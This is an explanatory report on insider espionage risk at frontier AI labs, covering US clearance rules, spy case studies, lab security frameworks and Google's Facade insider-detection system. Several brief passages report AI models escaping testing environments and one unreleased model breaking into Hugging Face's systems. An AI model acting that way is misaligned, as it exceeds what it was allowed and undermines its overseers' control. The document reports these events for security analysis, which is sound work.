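Applicants have long filled out a questionnaire called Standard Form 86. They list any partner they live with, as well as their parents, siblings, children, spouse and in-laws, with each relative's birth date, citizenship and address. They also name foreigners with whom they or their partner have had close ties in the past seven years. For relatives who live abroad and are not US citizens, they state how often they are in touch and whether the relative has links to a foreign government, army or intelligence service.

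FEDCAS (2019), a service that advises applicants, points out that the form does not ask for facts that might make a foreign tie less worrying, though applicants can add them as comments. The omission is most harmful for interim clearances, which officials grant before investigators have had time to gather such facts.

People who receive a clearance must then report changes in their lives. The Director of National Intelligence sets the rules as the government's Security Executive Agent, according to a briefing from the director's office, *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*. The Security Executive Agent's directive, *Reporting Requirements for Personnel with Access to Classified Information*, took effect in June 2017 and requires more reporting from people with higher access.

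| Access | What the holder must report |
|---|---|
| Any classified information | Private trips abroad, usually for approval beforehand; contact with suspected foreign intelligence; continuing ties of affection or obligation with foreigners; certain worrying behaviour by cleared colleagues |
| Secret or Confidential | All of the above, plus foreign citizenship or passports, arrests, serious debts, and attempts to coerce, blackmail or entice the holder into revealing secrets |
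| Top Secret | All of the above, plus marriage, a live-in partner, a foreign roommate who stays over 30 days, and foreign property, bank accounts or business interests |

Whether a clearance holder must report contact with a foreigner depends on the nature of the relationship. Casual contact is exempt, but the holder must report a close friend even if the two have only met online. The report includes the friend's name, citizenship and occupation, and how often the two are in touch. The holder needs to update it only if the relationship changes significantly.

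Since February 2021, these rules have applied to more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 private company sites, according to *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting* from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most background checks. The Defense Department acknowledged early on that thousands of separate travel reports would burden employees and security staff.

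Reporting also depends on the clearance holder's honesty. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US defence research centre PERSEREC, describes Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at US Pacific Command with a Top Secret clearance. In 2011 he met a Chinese graduate student at a defence conference, and they later began an affair. His clearance required him to disclose her, but he gave a masculine version of her name on the forms. He gave her classified information about subjects including nuclear war plans, and a court sentenced him to more than seven years in prison. Prosecutors did not charge the student.

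Investigators used to review clearance holders only every five or ten years. Automated checks of criminal, financial and other records now run between these reviews or replace them. *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes holders' own reports as an important part of this continuous evaluation. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency is also using AI to make what one official called "little tiny decisions" before a human looks at them.

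Faster checks of American records will find an arrest or an unpaid debt sooner, but they will not find a police visit to an employee's mother in another country. The government will probably learn of that visit only if the employee reports it.

### How officials judge foreign ties

Security Executive Agent Directive 4, the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, sets out the criteria officials use to decide who gets and keeps a clearance. It covers 13 areas of concern, including debt, drugs and dishonesty. Guideline B deals with foreign influence.

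Having a foreign relative does not automatically disqualify an applicant for a security clearance, but officials look for contact that creates "a heightened risk of foreign exploitation, inducement, manipulation, pressure, or coercion". They consider which country the relative lives in and whether that country is known to target Americans for secrets. They may also worry about large investments abroad and about someone who shares the applicant's home, whatever that person's citizenship.

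Guideline B then lists facts that can reduce the concern. The relative's country and position may make a conflict of interest unlikely, or the applicant's ties to the United States may be much stronger. Contact may be rare and casual, or part of government business. The applicant may have promptly reported approaches and threats, or their foreign investments may be too small or routine to give anyone leverage.

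Officials are supposed to weigh all of this together with the rest of the applicant's life, an approach the guidelines call the whole-person concept. But they must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so they should deny a clearance when the case is evenly balanced.

### An applicant with parents in Chengdu

Suppose an engineer called Lin applies for a clearance. She was born in Chengdu, China, and is now a US citizen. Her husband is American, their children go to school in Oakland, and all the family's savings are in the United States. Lin's mother is a retired teacher in Chengdu and her father works for a state-owned electricity company. Lin phones them every Sunday and visits every other year.

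Lin has close contact with two foreign relatives in a country known for seeking American secrets, so Guideline B applies to her even though nobody has approached her.

Lin's mother is retired, which helps a little because officials in Chengdu can't threaten her job. Her father's employer counts against Lin because the state could dismiss or promote him. Lin phones her parents every week, so she can't say her contact with them is casual. She has no property in China, so she has no financial interest to explain.

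Her best argument is that her husband, children and home are in California. Guideline B counts "deep and longstanding relationships and loyalties in the United States" in an applicant's favor if they are strong enough that officials can expect her to put American interests first. But a home in Oakland is limited evidence of how she would behave if someone threatened her parents, which is what officials would have to predict.

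An applicant with relatives abroad may be granted or refused a clearance. She would probably have little trouble if her parents lived in Canada, but a refusal would be much more likely if her brother worked for China's Ministry of State Security. If she left her father's employer off the form and investigators found out, the omission could hurt her case more than the employer itself, because dishonesty is a separate ground for refusal.

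Apart from the omission, none of this depends on Lin having done anything wrong. The guidelines forbid discrimination by national origin, and the government can argue that it is judging where her parents live and who has power over them. For many immigrants, though, those facts are hard to separate from national origin.

A clearance holder who reports that someone has threatened her parents in Chengdu may not get much help for them, since the American government has little power there. Her agency can move her to work that doesn't involve the secrets, which gives the people making the threat less reason to continue if they learn of the move.

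### What is known about American spies

PERSEREC has tracked Americans who, since 1947, have spied or tried to. Herbig divides 209 of them into three groups by when they began and counts their main motives.

| Main motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Grievance, usually about work | 12 | 5 | 10 |
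| Wish to please someone | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 |

Coercion played a part in only two of the 67 cases since 1990, even counting secondary motives. Money played a part in 37, divided loyalties in 30 and grievance in 20, and many people had more than one motive. Researchers inferred the motives from published accounts, so the exact figures are uncertain. But people who are caught have a reason to claim they were forced, which makes the low number for coercion more convincing.

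During the Cold War, Communist governments could threaten people in Eastern Europe to put pressure on their relatives in the West. Herbig thinks this kind of coercion largely ended with the fall of the Berlin Wall. Someone whose parents live under an authoritarian government could still face it. Blackmail over homosexuality also became much less effective as Americans became more accepting.

At least 31 of the 67 people (46%) who began spying since 1990 had foreign relatives, compared with 24% in the 1980s and 53% before that. The true shares may be higher, because the researchers grouped people with no foreign relatives together with people whose family ties were unknown. They also did not report how many cleared employees who never spied had foreign relatives, so these figures don't show whether having foreign relatives makes a person more likely to spy.

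Most of the recent spies volunteered, but 27 were recruited: 16 by a foreign intelligence service, eight by a friend and three by a family member. Friends and family therefore recruited about one in six of those whose route into spying is known. Some of these friends were backed by intelligence services.

Tai Shen Kuo, a New Orleans furniture importer who secretly worked for a Chinese contact, recruited two such friends. One was James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer from Kuo's country club. In the late 1990s, Fondren began writing papers for Kuo's contact for pay, travelled to China to meet him, and then exchanged dozens of emails with him. Fondren took a government job in 2001 and regained his Top Secret clearance, and he kept writing for Kuo until 2008.

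Kuo's other recruit, the Pentagon weapons analyst Gregg Bergersen, believed his information was going to Taiwan. Kuo paid for Bergersen's gambling in Las Vegas and offered him a future job. Questions about paid outside work and generous friends might have exposed either man, though questions about relatives in China probably would not have.

The study also includes relatives without clearances who helped a spy. Gwendolyn Myers copied out the notes that her husband, a State Department analyst, brought home. The couple spied for Cuba for about 30 years and took no money. Of the 67 most recent offenders, 29 had no clearance when they began, so the rules for clearance holders did not cover them.

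All these figures describe people who came to the authorities' attention, including a few who were never convicted. They may omit careful spies, and they exclude employees who report a threat against their parents and disclose nothing. The data also stop in 2015 and cover only American citizens, which is a serious limitation for labs with many foreign staff.

*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021), a study for the libertarian Cato Institute, uses a wider definition that includes spying for commercial purposes. Nowrasteh identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 were foreign-born, 583 were born in the United States, and 12 were of unknown origin.

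Foreign-born people are therefore greatly overrepresented among known spies. But 890 identified spies over 30 years is only about 30 a year. The foreign-born population grew from roughly 20 million to 45 million in that time, so the annual rate is about one per million foreign-born residents. The rate among people who can reach valuable secrets must be higher, but nobody has published it for AI labs.

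### Jinchao Wei and his mother

Jinchao Wei, a US Navy sailor born in China, had a clearance and served on the amphibious assault ship *Essex*. In February 2022 a Chinese intelligence officer posing as a naval enthusiast contacted him on social media. Eight days later Wei told a friend in the Navy that the offer was plainly espionage. The friend suggested deleting the contact, but Wei moved the conversation to another encrypted app the next day and began spying.

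Over the next 18 months, Wei sold the officer about 60 technical and operating manuals for more than $12,000, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 16 Years for Spying*. The officer also offered Wei and his mother a trip to China. A jury convicted Wei of espionage and five other crimes in August 2025 but acquitted him of naturalization fraud. In January 2026, a judge sentenced him to 200 months in prison.

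At a hearing in August 2023, prosecutors asked a judge to keep Wei in jail. They also alleged that his mother had encouraged him to cooperate with the officer because it might help him get a job with the Chinese government one day, according to the Taipei Times (2023) and the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP. They did not name her in court.

She allegedly gave this advice when Wei went home to Wisconsin for Christmas, according to The Daily Beast's *U.S. Navy Sailor’s Mom Encouraged Him to Pass Intel to China*. By then he had been sending information for about nine months. If the allegation is true, she may have helped keep him spying, but she did not get him to start. The Justice Department's summary of the trial evidence does not mention her encouragement, so it remains a prosecutor's claim from a detention hearing.

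His mother was living in Wisconsin, so a rule covering only relatives abroad would not have applied to her. The alleged pressure was also a hope for her son's career, which is more like an offer to benefit the family than a threat.

Wei had recently received Navy training on how foreign governments recruit people, and he recognized the approach within days. But he did not report the contact, as Directive 3 required him to do as soon as he suspected foreign intelligence. His friend gave sensible advice but, as far as the public account shows, did not tell anyone who could have stopped Wei.

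### Chinese pressure on relatives at home

Governments may still use relatives to influence people abroad, despite the decline of coercion in PERSEREC's data. In one case described by American prosecutors, people working for the Chinese government brought a former Wuhan official's elderly father to New Jersey in 2017 to press his son to return to China and face corruption charges. A note later left at the son's house said that his wife and children would be all right if he went back and spent ten years in prison. In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men for their parts in the scheme.

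Journalists and minorities have described similar pressure. In 2018, Uyghur reporters at Radio Free Asia in Washington said that authorities in Xinjiang had detained dozens of their relatives. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that Chinese officials had threatened to detain the families of Uyghurs abroad who refused to return or inform on other Uyghurs.

Chinese officials wanted most of these people for something they had done or said, or for what they knew about other exiles. No public case shows officials using the same pressure to get model weights from a lab employee. But the cases do show that officials know how to find relatives and use them to pressure people who have moved to the United States.

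In 2025 a US counterintelligence report listed coercion of students and faculty among the ways China obtains American research. The report blamed the Chinese government and its intelligence services, and said Chinese Americans are often their victims, according to The Washington Times (2025).

China has similar worries about its own researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because officials feared they would reveal secrets. Soon after, some employees of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly had to hand in their passports. If a lab employee's brother works at such a company, the family may be able to meet only in China, where Chinese officials can reach the employee more easily.

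### The personnel files stolen in 2015

A government has to collect information about applicants' relatives to judge whether they make the applicant vulnerable, and a foreign intelligence service would want the same information. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management discovered that hackers had copied its background-check files. The theft exposed the Social Security numbers of 21.5 million people, of whom 19.7 million had applied for a background check. Most of the other 1.8 million were applicants' spouses or live-in partners.

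The breach affected even more people, because the files also named parents, siblings, friends and foreign contacts whose Social Security numbers were not on the forms. Applicants had also described debts, drug use and mental health treatment. The hackers also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. American officials suspected China, but the Chinese government denied responsibility.

Someone who holds such a file can learn who an employee's relatives are without watching her home. They may also learn which problems she would least like her employer to know about. OPM could offer people credit monitoring, but it could not change the family ties listed in their files.

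A lab that copied the government's form would create a smaller version of the same target and would probably have less experience protecting it. The lab could collect much less, for example by recording that an employee has close family in a country of concern and has discussed what to do if someone approaches them, but not the relatives' names and addresses. It could also keep these records separate from the main personnel system and delete them when the employee leaves.

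### The case for clearances at frontier labs

A government can check foreign-intelligence records and interview former neighbours, while a lab mostly has to rely on what an applicant tells it. The government also has an established process for handling reports of foreign contacts. Clearance rules already apply outside government, to a million employees of private companies.

The threat to large technology companies also looks increasingly like the threat to states. The chief executive of the intelligence company Strider says foreign spies target these companies "in the same way" as countries (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025), a report for the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that insiders are the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage.

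Alfozan's arrest in October 2026 strengthened the political case. Later that month, advocacy groups warned that a lack of federal oversight of foreign workers at AI companies left trade secrets exposed, according to *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn* (Casiano, 2026).

A general clearance requirement could remove a large part of a lab's research staff because, with limited exceptions, only US citizens can hold a clearance. In 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers working at American institutions had done their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, according to the research group MacroPolo. The country of a first degree is only a rough guide to origin, and some of these researchers have since become citizens.

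Katrina Mulligan, who works on national security at OpenAI, called in April 2026 for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for such workers. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan et al., 2026) reports that she described them as a "national strategic asset". Faster citizenship would make more people eligible for a clearance, but it would not change who has power over their parents.

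### The China Initiative and discrimination law

Critics of wider vetting often point to the China Initiative, a programme the Justice Department began in 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage. MIT Technology Review examined 77 of its cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90% of the 148 people charged were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, though some cases were still open. Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge of economic espionage or trade secret theft under the main federal law. Many of the others involved academics accused of failing to disclose ties to China.

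The programme also produced serious espionage convictions, including that of a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal jet engine technology. The Justice Department ended the programme in February 2022, saying it had found no sign that prosecutors had acted out of bias but acknowledging that the programme had created a harmful perception of unequal treatment.

That perception did harm. In a survey of about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% felt pressure to leave the country. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower. Even so, a researcher who leaves a lab because of suspicion takes her know-how with her, possibly to a rival country.

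Federal law also limits what a lab can do on its own. It generally bars employers from discriminating by national origin, and it protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from discrimination over citizenship status. Exceptions exist for jobs where a law, executive order or government contract imposes a security requirement. A lab that decided without such a requirement not to hire people with parents in China could not easily rely on these exceptions.

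In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for allegedly refusing to hire refugees and asylum recipients, whom export control law allowed it to employ. The department dropped the case in 2025 under a new administration, so no court decided whether SpaceX had broken the law. A lab faces less legal risk if it asks everyone in a sensitive role the same questions, regardless of citizenship.

### Proposals in 2026

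The US government briefly imposed something close to a nationality ban in June 2026, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models. Because Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, it suspended access worldwide, including for its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

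Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models altogether, but objections from the industry reportedly kept the idea out of an executive order that month. Such a ban would be simple to state and would reduce some risks, but it would not have excluded the 44 of the 67 most recent spies in PERSEREC's data who were born in the United States, or the naturalized citizens among the others.

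Other proposals are narrower. A bill by Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly would direct the National Security Agency (NSA) to find weaknesses in advanced AI systems and issue guidance against theft and espionage, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. New Kerala (2026) reported that a group of senators has urged the government to bar Chinese citizens from its national laboratories, where about 2,000 of them were working by 2025. That proposal does not cover private AI companies.

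In December 2026 the NSA was considering whether to require clearances for AI work on cryptography and to see the findings first. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work. A rule like this would cover one dangerous subject instead of a whole company. Its critics doubt that any government can keep mathematical results to itself, and researchers abroad would not need an American clearance to look for them.

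A clearance requirement for the people who can copy model weights would be easier to defend. A lab that has cut that group to a few dozen, as some of RAND's experts recommended, could probably fill most of the posts with eligible people, and the government could investigate each of them properly. Unpublished methods are harder to protect this way, because hundreds of researchers may know some of them. Requiring clearances for all of those researchers would exclude many who have done nothing wrong. Fondren's case also shows that a clearance can still go to someone already working for a foreign contact.

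## What the labs do to protect staff and limit their access

Frontier labs cannot grant security clearances, but they can vet employees, monitor their activity on company systems and limit how much any one of them can take. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all do some of this. In public, they mostly discuss offices and company computers and say very little about homes or relatives.

### Hiring, offices and approvals

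Before listing its shares in November 2026, Anthropic filed a document setting out the risks to investors. The company wrote that it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects more of them. It also warned that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure its current staff, according to Constantin's summary of a Financial Times article. Companies tend to list every risk they can think of in such filings, since shareholders may sue over one they left out, so this warning is not evidence that anyone has applied such pressure. The statement about false identities is stronger evidence because it describes something that has already happened.

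Anthropic has recruited people from American intelligence agencies to watch its own staff in "internal risk" jobs. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security since August 2025, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and has different access rules for private and public meeting rooms. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a Menlo Park building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The Financial Times got much of this from people familiar with the companies' plans, so outsiders can't check how strictly the companies apply the rules.

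Separate areas would hinder an engineer who wanted to hide a recorder in an executive meeting room, if his pass didn't open the door. They offer no protection against a researcher who already works in the closed area and has been bribed or threatened.

According to The Korea Daily, leading labs require staff to use privacy screens on public transport, and companies warn them about wearing clothes that show the company's name. Staff must also wipe whiteboards so that cleaners can't read them.

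For model weights, the labs rely more on technical limits. OpenAI (2026) says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it encrypts unreleased weights, logs access in detail and requires approval from several people. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls in May 2025, including approval by two people for access to weights. It also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and lets only approved software run on employees' devices. The software restriction should stop malware hidden in a free download, though only on company computers. Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data preliminary and has not published the permitted speed, so outsiders can't work out how long it would take to steal the weights.

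### Which insiders the safety frameworks cover

Each of the four companies publishes a safety framework that explains how it will manage the most serious risks from its models. These frameworks differ in which attackers they cover.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's main security standard, ASL-3, was meant to withstand attackers including criminal groups, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It did not cover "sophisticated" insiders or insiders working for a state. A sophisticated insider was anyone who had standing access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access to them. Before May 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its policy history.

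An engineer who handles weights is the employee most worth threatening through a relative, and Anthropic's 2025 standard did not cover that engineer. Anthropic still had some protection, because requiring a second approver hinders any employee acting alone, but it did not promise that its controls would be enough.

Outside critics thought even the remaining promise was too broad. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* pointed out that corporate spies could include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The dispute was partly about whether a cloud company's employees count as insiders if they can access the machines that process the weights.

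Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that developers have security at about RAND's fourth level once models can do the work of a lab's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Developers should also be able to argue that no malicious insider, not even the chief executive or anyone else with the highest access, could use the models to cause a catastrophe.

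Anthropic says it can't commit to this alone, because careful companies would fall behind and those with the weakest protections would set the pace. But it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it designed when the most dangerous insiders were out of scope. Anthropic therefore takes insiders more seriously under the new policy than under the old one, but doesn't firmly promise to stop them.

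According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, by January 2027 the company aims to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. It calls this "eyes on everything". It also aims to strengthen security broadly across its internal systems by July 2027.

The company is also testing how its staff could work on isolated networks, which RAND's highest security level requires. In May 2026 it doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype and was measuring how much the restrictions slowed work. It had done less work on the corresponding physical security.

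In a three-sentence passage on insiders, OpenAI says that it screens and regularly trains employees and contractors, and monitors internal systems for unusual activity. The third sentence is about containing AI models. The passage doesn't explain what screening involves or whether it is stricter for people with access to model weights. More detail may come, since OpenAI is rewriting its broader Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

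For models that could give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework recommended security at about RAND's second level, which does not cover insiders. It recommended higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Meta's February 2025 framework said the company would restrict its most dangerous models to a small number of experts. It also said Meta would prevent theft as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable", a commercial condition that leaves the company considerable discretion.

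### What OpenAI's employees warned about

Some OpenAI employees have been much less confident in the company's security than its framework suggests. Citing five people familiar with the matter, Reuters reported in November 2026 that staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders and board about lax security since before ChatGPT came out in 2022 (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). Some of the employees who complained concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. They argued that foreign governments could get sensitive information about the company's technology relatively easily.

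One complaint was that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository. Anyone who could open it could read the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository was large and confusing, which may have deterred some thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. A criminal who got into one employee's account, as happened at Disney, might have learned about many teams' work.

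OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository does not contain model weights or other critical details of its models. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

Both accounts can be true, since some of the complaints are about past practice. The reply is reassuring about the weights but less so about know-how, because a thief may value code that its owner doesn't consider sensitive.

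Internal AI tools make broad access more dangerous because employees can find documents without knowing where they are. According to a court filing, Alfozan used OpenAI's employee assistant to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to find out who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. A lab can reduce this risk by limiting which documents each employee can search with the tool.

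In August, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive at OpenAI, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. On 2 November, OpenAI announced that outside researchers would join a "security sprint" (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026)). Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense.

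An earlier New York Times report supports his view. Two employees told executives that the company's model tests were not secure enough, and the executives replied that testing had to continue as fast as possible to keep releases on time (The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026)). Some of the models later escaped their testing environments. The warnings were about test security rather than threats or bribes to employees, but staff who see colleagues' warnings ignored may be slower to report a suspicious approach to their family.

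### How Google's Facade looks for insiders

Google has used a system called Facade since 2018 to find employees who may be misusing their access. *Facade* (2024), a paper by the system's developers, describes how it examines records of employees opening documents, searching databases and sending requests to internal services.

A simple rule, such as flagging anyone who opens 500 files in a day, would catch busy people and miss a patient thief. Facade instead measures how well each action fits the person who took it:

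1. The system describes a document or other resource by who has used it before.
2. It describes an employee by what that person has accessed in the past and by the colleagues they work with.
3. A neural network converts both descriptions into lists of numbers, which are close together if the person and the resource seem to belong together.
4. If they are unusually far apart, the system can alert an investigator.

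Suppose a payroll specialist opens the design document for a new training cluster. The system would rate this access as unusual because the document's usual readers are hardware engineers and none of her close colleagues has opened it. If she moved to the hardware team, the system would soon rate the same access as normal. Because it relies on access history and colleagues, the system can also assess activity involving new employees and documents that were not in its training data.

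Google has very few confirmed thefts to train such a system on, so the developers used only ordinary records. They treated real accesses as examples of normal behaviour and created suspicious examples by pairing an employee with something somebody else had opened.

The developers report that Facade wrongly flags fewer than 0.01% of people when it looks for attackers, and as few as 0.0003% of single actions. Even these rates can create a lot of work at a large company. If staff open documents ten million times a day, 0.0003% is 30 false alarms a day. If the system checks 100,000 employees, 0.01% is ten innocent people, so if there were only one real thief, an alert would usually be wrong. At a lab with 5,000 employees, the same rate would produce an average of one false suspect for every two checks of the whole staff, which a small team could easily investigate.

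A low false-alarm rate doesn't show how many thieves the system misses. Employees who steal files from their own projects, including those who do it because someone has threatened their parents, look much like employees doing their jobs. The records also don't capture photographs of a screen or conversations at home.

### What Google missed in the Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI supercomputers. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files about the chips and software Google uses to train large models. According to the federal indictment, he pasted text into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. Over about a year he took more than 1,000 files.

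A few weeks after the first upload, a Chinese AI company offered him a job as its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. From October 2022 he spent around five months in China and met investors there. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, while still working for Google.

Google detected an upload in December 2023, more than 18 months after the first one. Ding told an investigator that he had only wanted evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He did not mention his earlier uploads. He then booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned.

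At the end of that month Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as another company's chief executive. It locked his laptop, searched its records and found the rest of the uploads. The FBI searched his home in January 2024, before his flight, and arrested him in March. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

Facade was already in use when Ding began copying. Google has not said whether Facade flagged him, but he had permission to read the files for his job, so his reading them may not have looked unusual. The clearest sign was that the text went to a private account. Converting the text to PDFs helped hide the transfer, and Google's network probably carries a lot of ordinary traffic to the company's own cloud service.

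In December 2023, another employee also scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States to make it look as if Ding was at work while he was in China. Badge records don't show who scanned a badge, so an employer that relies on them also needs a camera or a guard who compares faces.

No public evidence suggests that anyone reached Ding through his family. His case is still useful for judging protections against targeting through personal relationships, because an employee acting under threat could take files in the same way. Google had the records it needed to find the theft, but apparently nobody reviewed them until the company had another reason to suspect him.

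In April 2026, Anthropic also learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. The contractors had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. This route had been open for several weeks, but Anthropic closed it within hours of the tip. Nobody took model weights or customer data, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A lab that vets and monitors only its own employees would miss contractors like these.

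### Who gets protection at home

Companies spend large sums on the safety of their top executives. In 2024 Meta spent about $27 million on security and private flights for Mark Zuckerberg, including a $14 million allowance for his and his family's security. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $8 million on Sundar Pichai's security that year. Nvidia spent about $3.5 million on Jensen Huang's in the year to January 2025. Guards and drivers can prevent a burglary or kidnapping, but they offer little protection against manipulation by someone the executive chooses to date.

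These figures are public because American rules require listed companies to disclose such benefits for their top executives, but not for engineers. Labs may therefore pay for some researchers' home security without disclosing it, but neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework promises such protection in its passages on security. Anthropic's policy treats family, romantic and shared-living ties as conflicts of interest when the company chooses outside experts to review its risk reports.

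Executives are easier to find and more likely to attract violence from strangers, which justifies some of the difference in protection. But an infrastructure engineer may have much more direct access to weights than a chief executive, so a lab that protects people by rank can miss those an attacker would most want to reach.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) offers a better model. It defines a high-risk individual as someone whose work or public status gives them access to, or influence over, sensitive information that could interest a foreign state. Its examples come from politics, academia, journalism and law. It doesn't list AI researchers, but those who have access to model weights or unpublished methods seem to fit the definition.

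The NCSC advises such people to keep work on devices their employer manages, update their own phones, use two-step login and replace old equipment. It also runs two voluntary services for people in public life, such as politicians and election candidates. One warns them if the agency learns of an attack on a personal account they have registered. The other blocks their personal devices from connecting to websites and servers the agency knows are malicious.

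A lab could offer similar help to every adult in an employee's household, including security keys, newer phones and a number to call for advice. If this cost $2,000 a year per household, covering 1,000 households would cost $2 million, less than a tenth of what Meta spent protecting Zuckerberg. Including parents who live elsewhere would cost more, but the lab could start with the employees who have the most sensitive access. The help would make ordinary account theft much harder, though it would not stop a kidnapper or an expensive spyware attack.

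### What an employer may ask of a household

A lab has good reason to monitor its own laptops and accounts, but much weaker grounds for monitoring a private phone. Living with an employee does not mean that a husband or flatmate has agreed to be monitored.

The law sets some limits. California generally forbids employers to ask employees or applicants for access to personal social media, which the law defines to include private email and text messages. Employers may still ask for information relevant to a misconduct investigation. California also requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation before anyone records it, so a lab can't simply record conversations in an engineer's home through a work laptop. In Europe, data protection law gives relatives rights over information the employer holds about them.

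A lab could ask employees for consent to scan their private messages, but they may not feel free to refuse when their jobs are at stake. Compulsory scanning would also create a store of secrets that an intruder could steal, as hackers stole the US background-check files. Couples who knew about the scanning could switch to a device the lab didn't know about.

Voluntary help avoids most of these problems if the lab keeps it separate from discipline. An outside company could check a family's devices and tell the lab only how many households had used the service. The company could also run a filter like the NCSC's instead of the lab, because whoever runs the filter may be able to see which websites people visit.

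The employee also needs a safe way to report an approach. American aviation has had a similar system for safety problems since 1976. Pilots and others can send NASA a confidential report, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports, though that number doesn't show how many accidents it has prevented.

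A lab could apply the same idea to an employee who clicked on a bad link, accepted a strange gift or told a new friend too much. It could promise not to punish honest mistakes that people report quickly, while keeping the right to suspend their access temporarily. The promise would not cover deliberate theft. An employee whose parents have been threatened needs a clearer assurance that asking for help will not end their career, even if the lab has to move them to other work. Without it, the person making the threat can truthfully say that telling the employer is risky.

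This approach depends on people coming forward, so it will miss someone like Ding. That is a reason to keep monitoring company systems, but Google would not have needed to watch his home to find the uploads, which passed through its own network.

### What law and official codes require

The strictest official text on insiders is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that follow the code's safety chapter must name the kinds of attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders, and train staff about insider threats. They must also run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control access to them. On social engineering, the code mentions filters for suspicious email, which don't catch messages sent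 to a private phone.

The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. OpenAI's short list of security measures closely follows the code's headings, which may explain why the list covers insiders at all. The EU's AI Act binds all four companies, but it requires only "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable models and the equipment that holds them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules.

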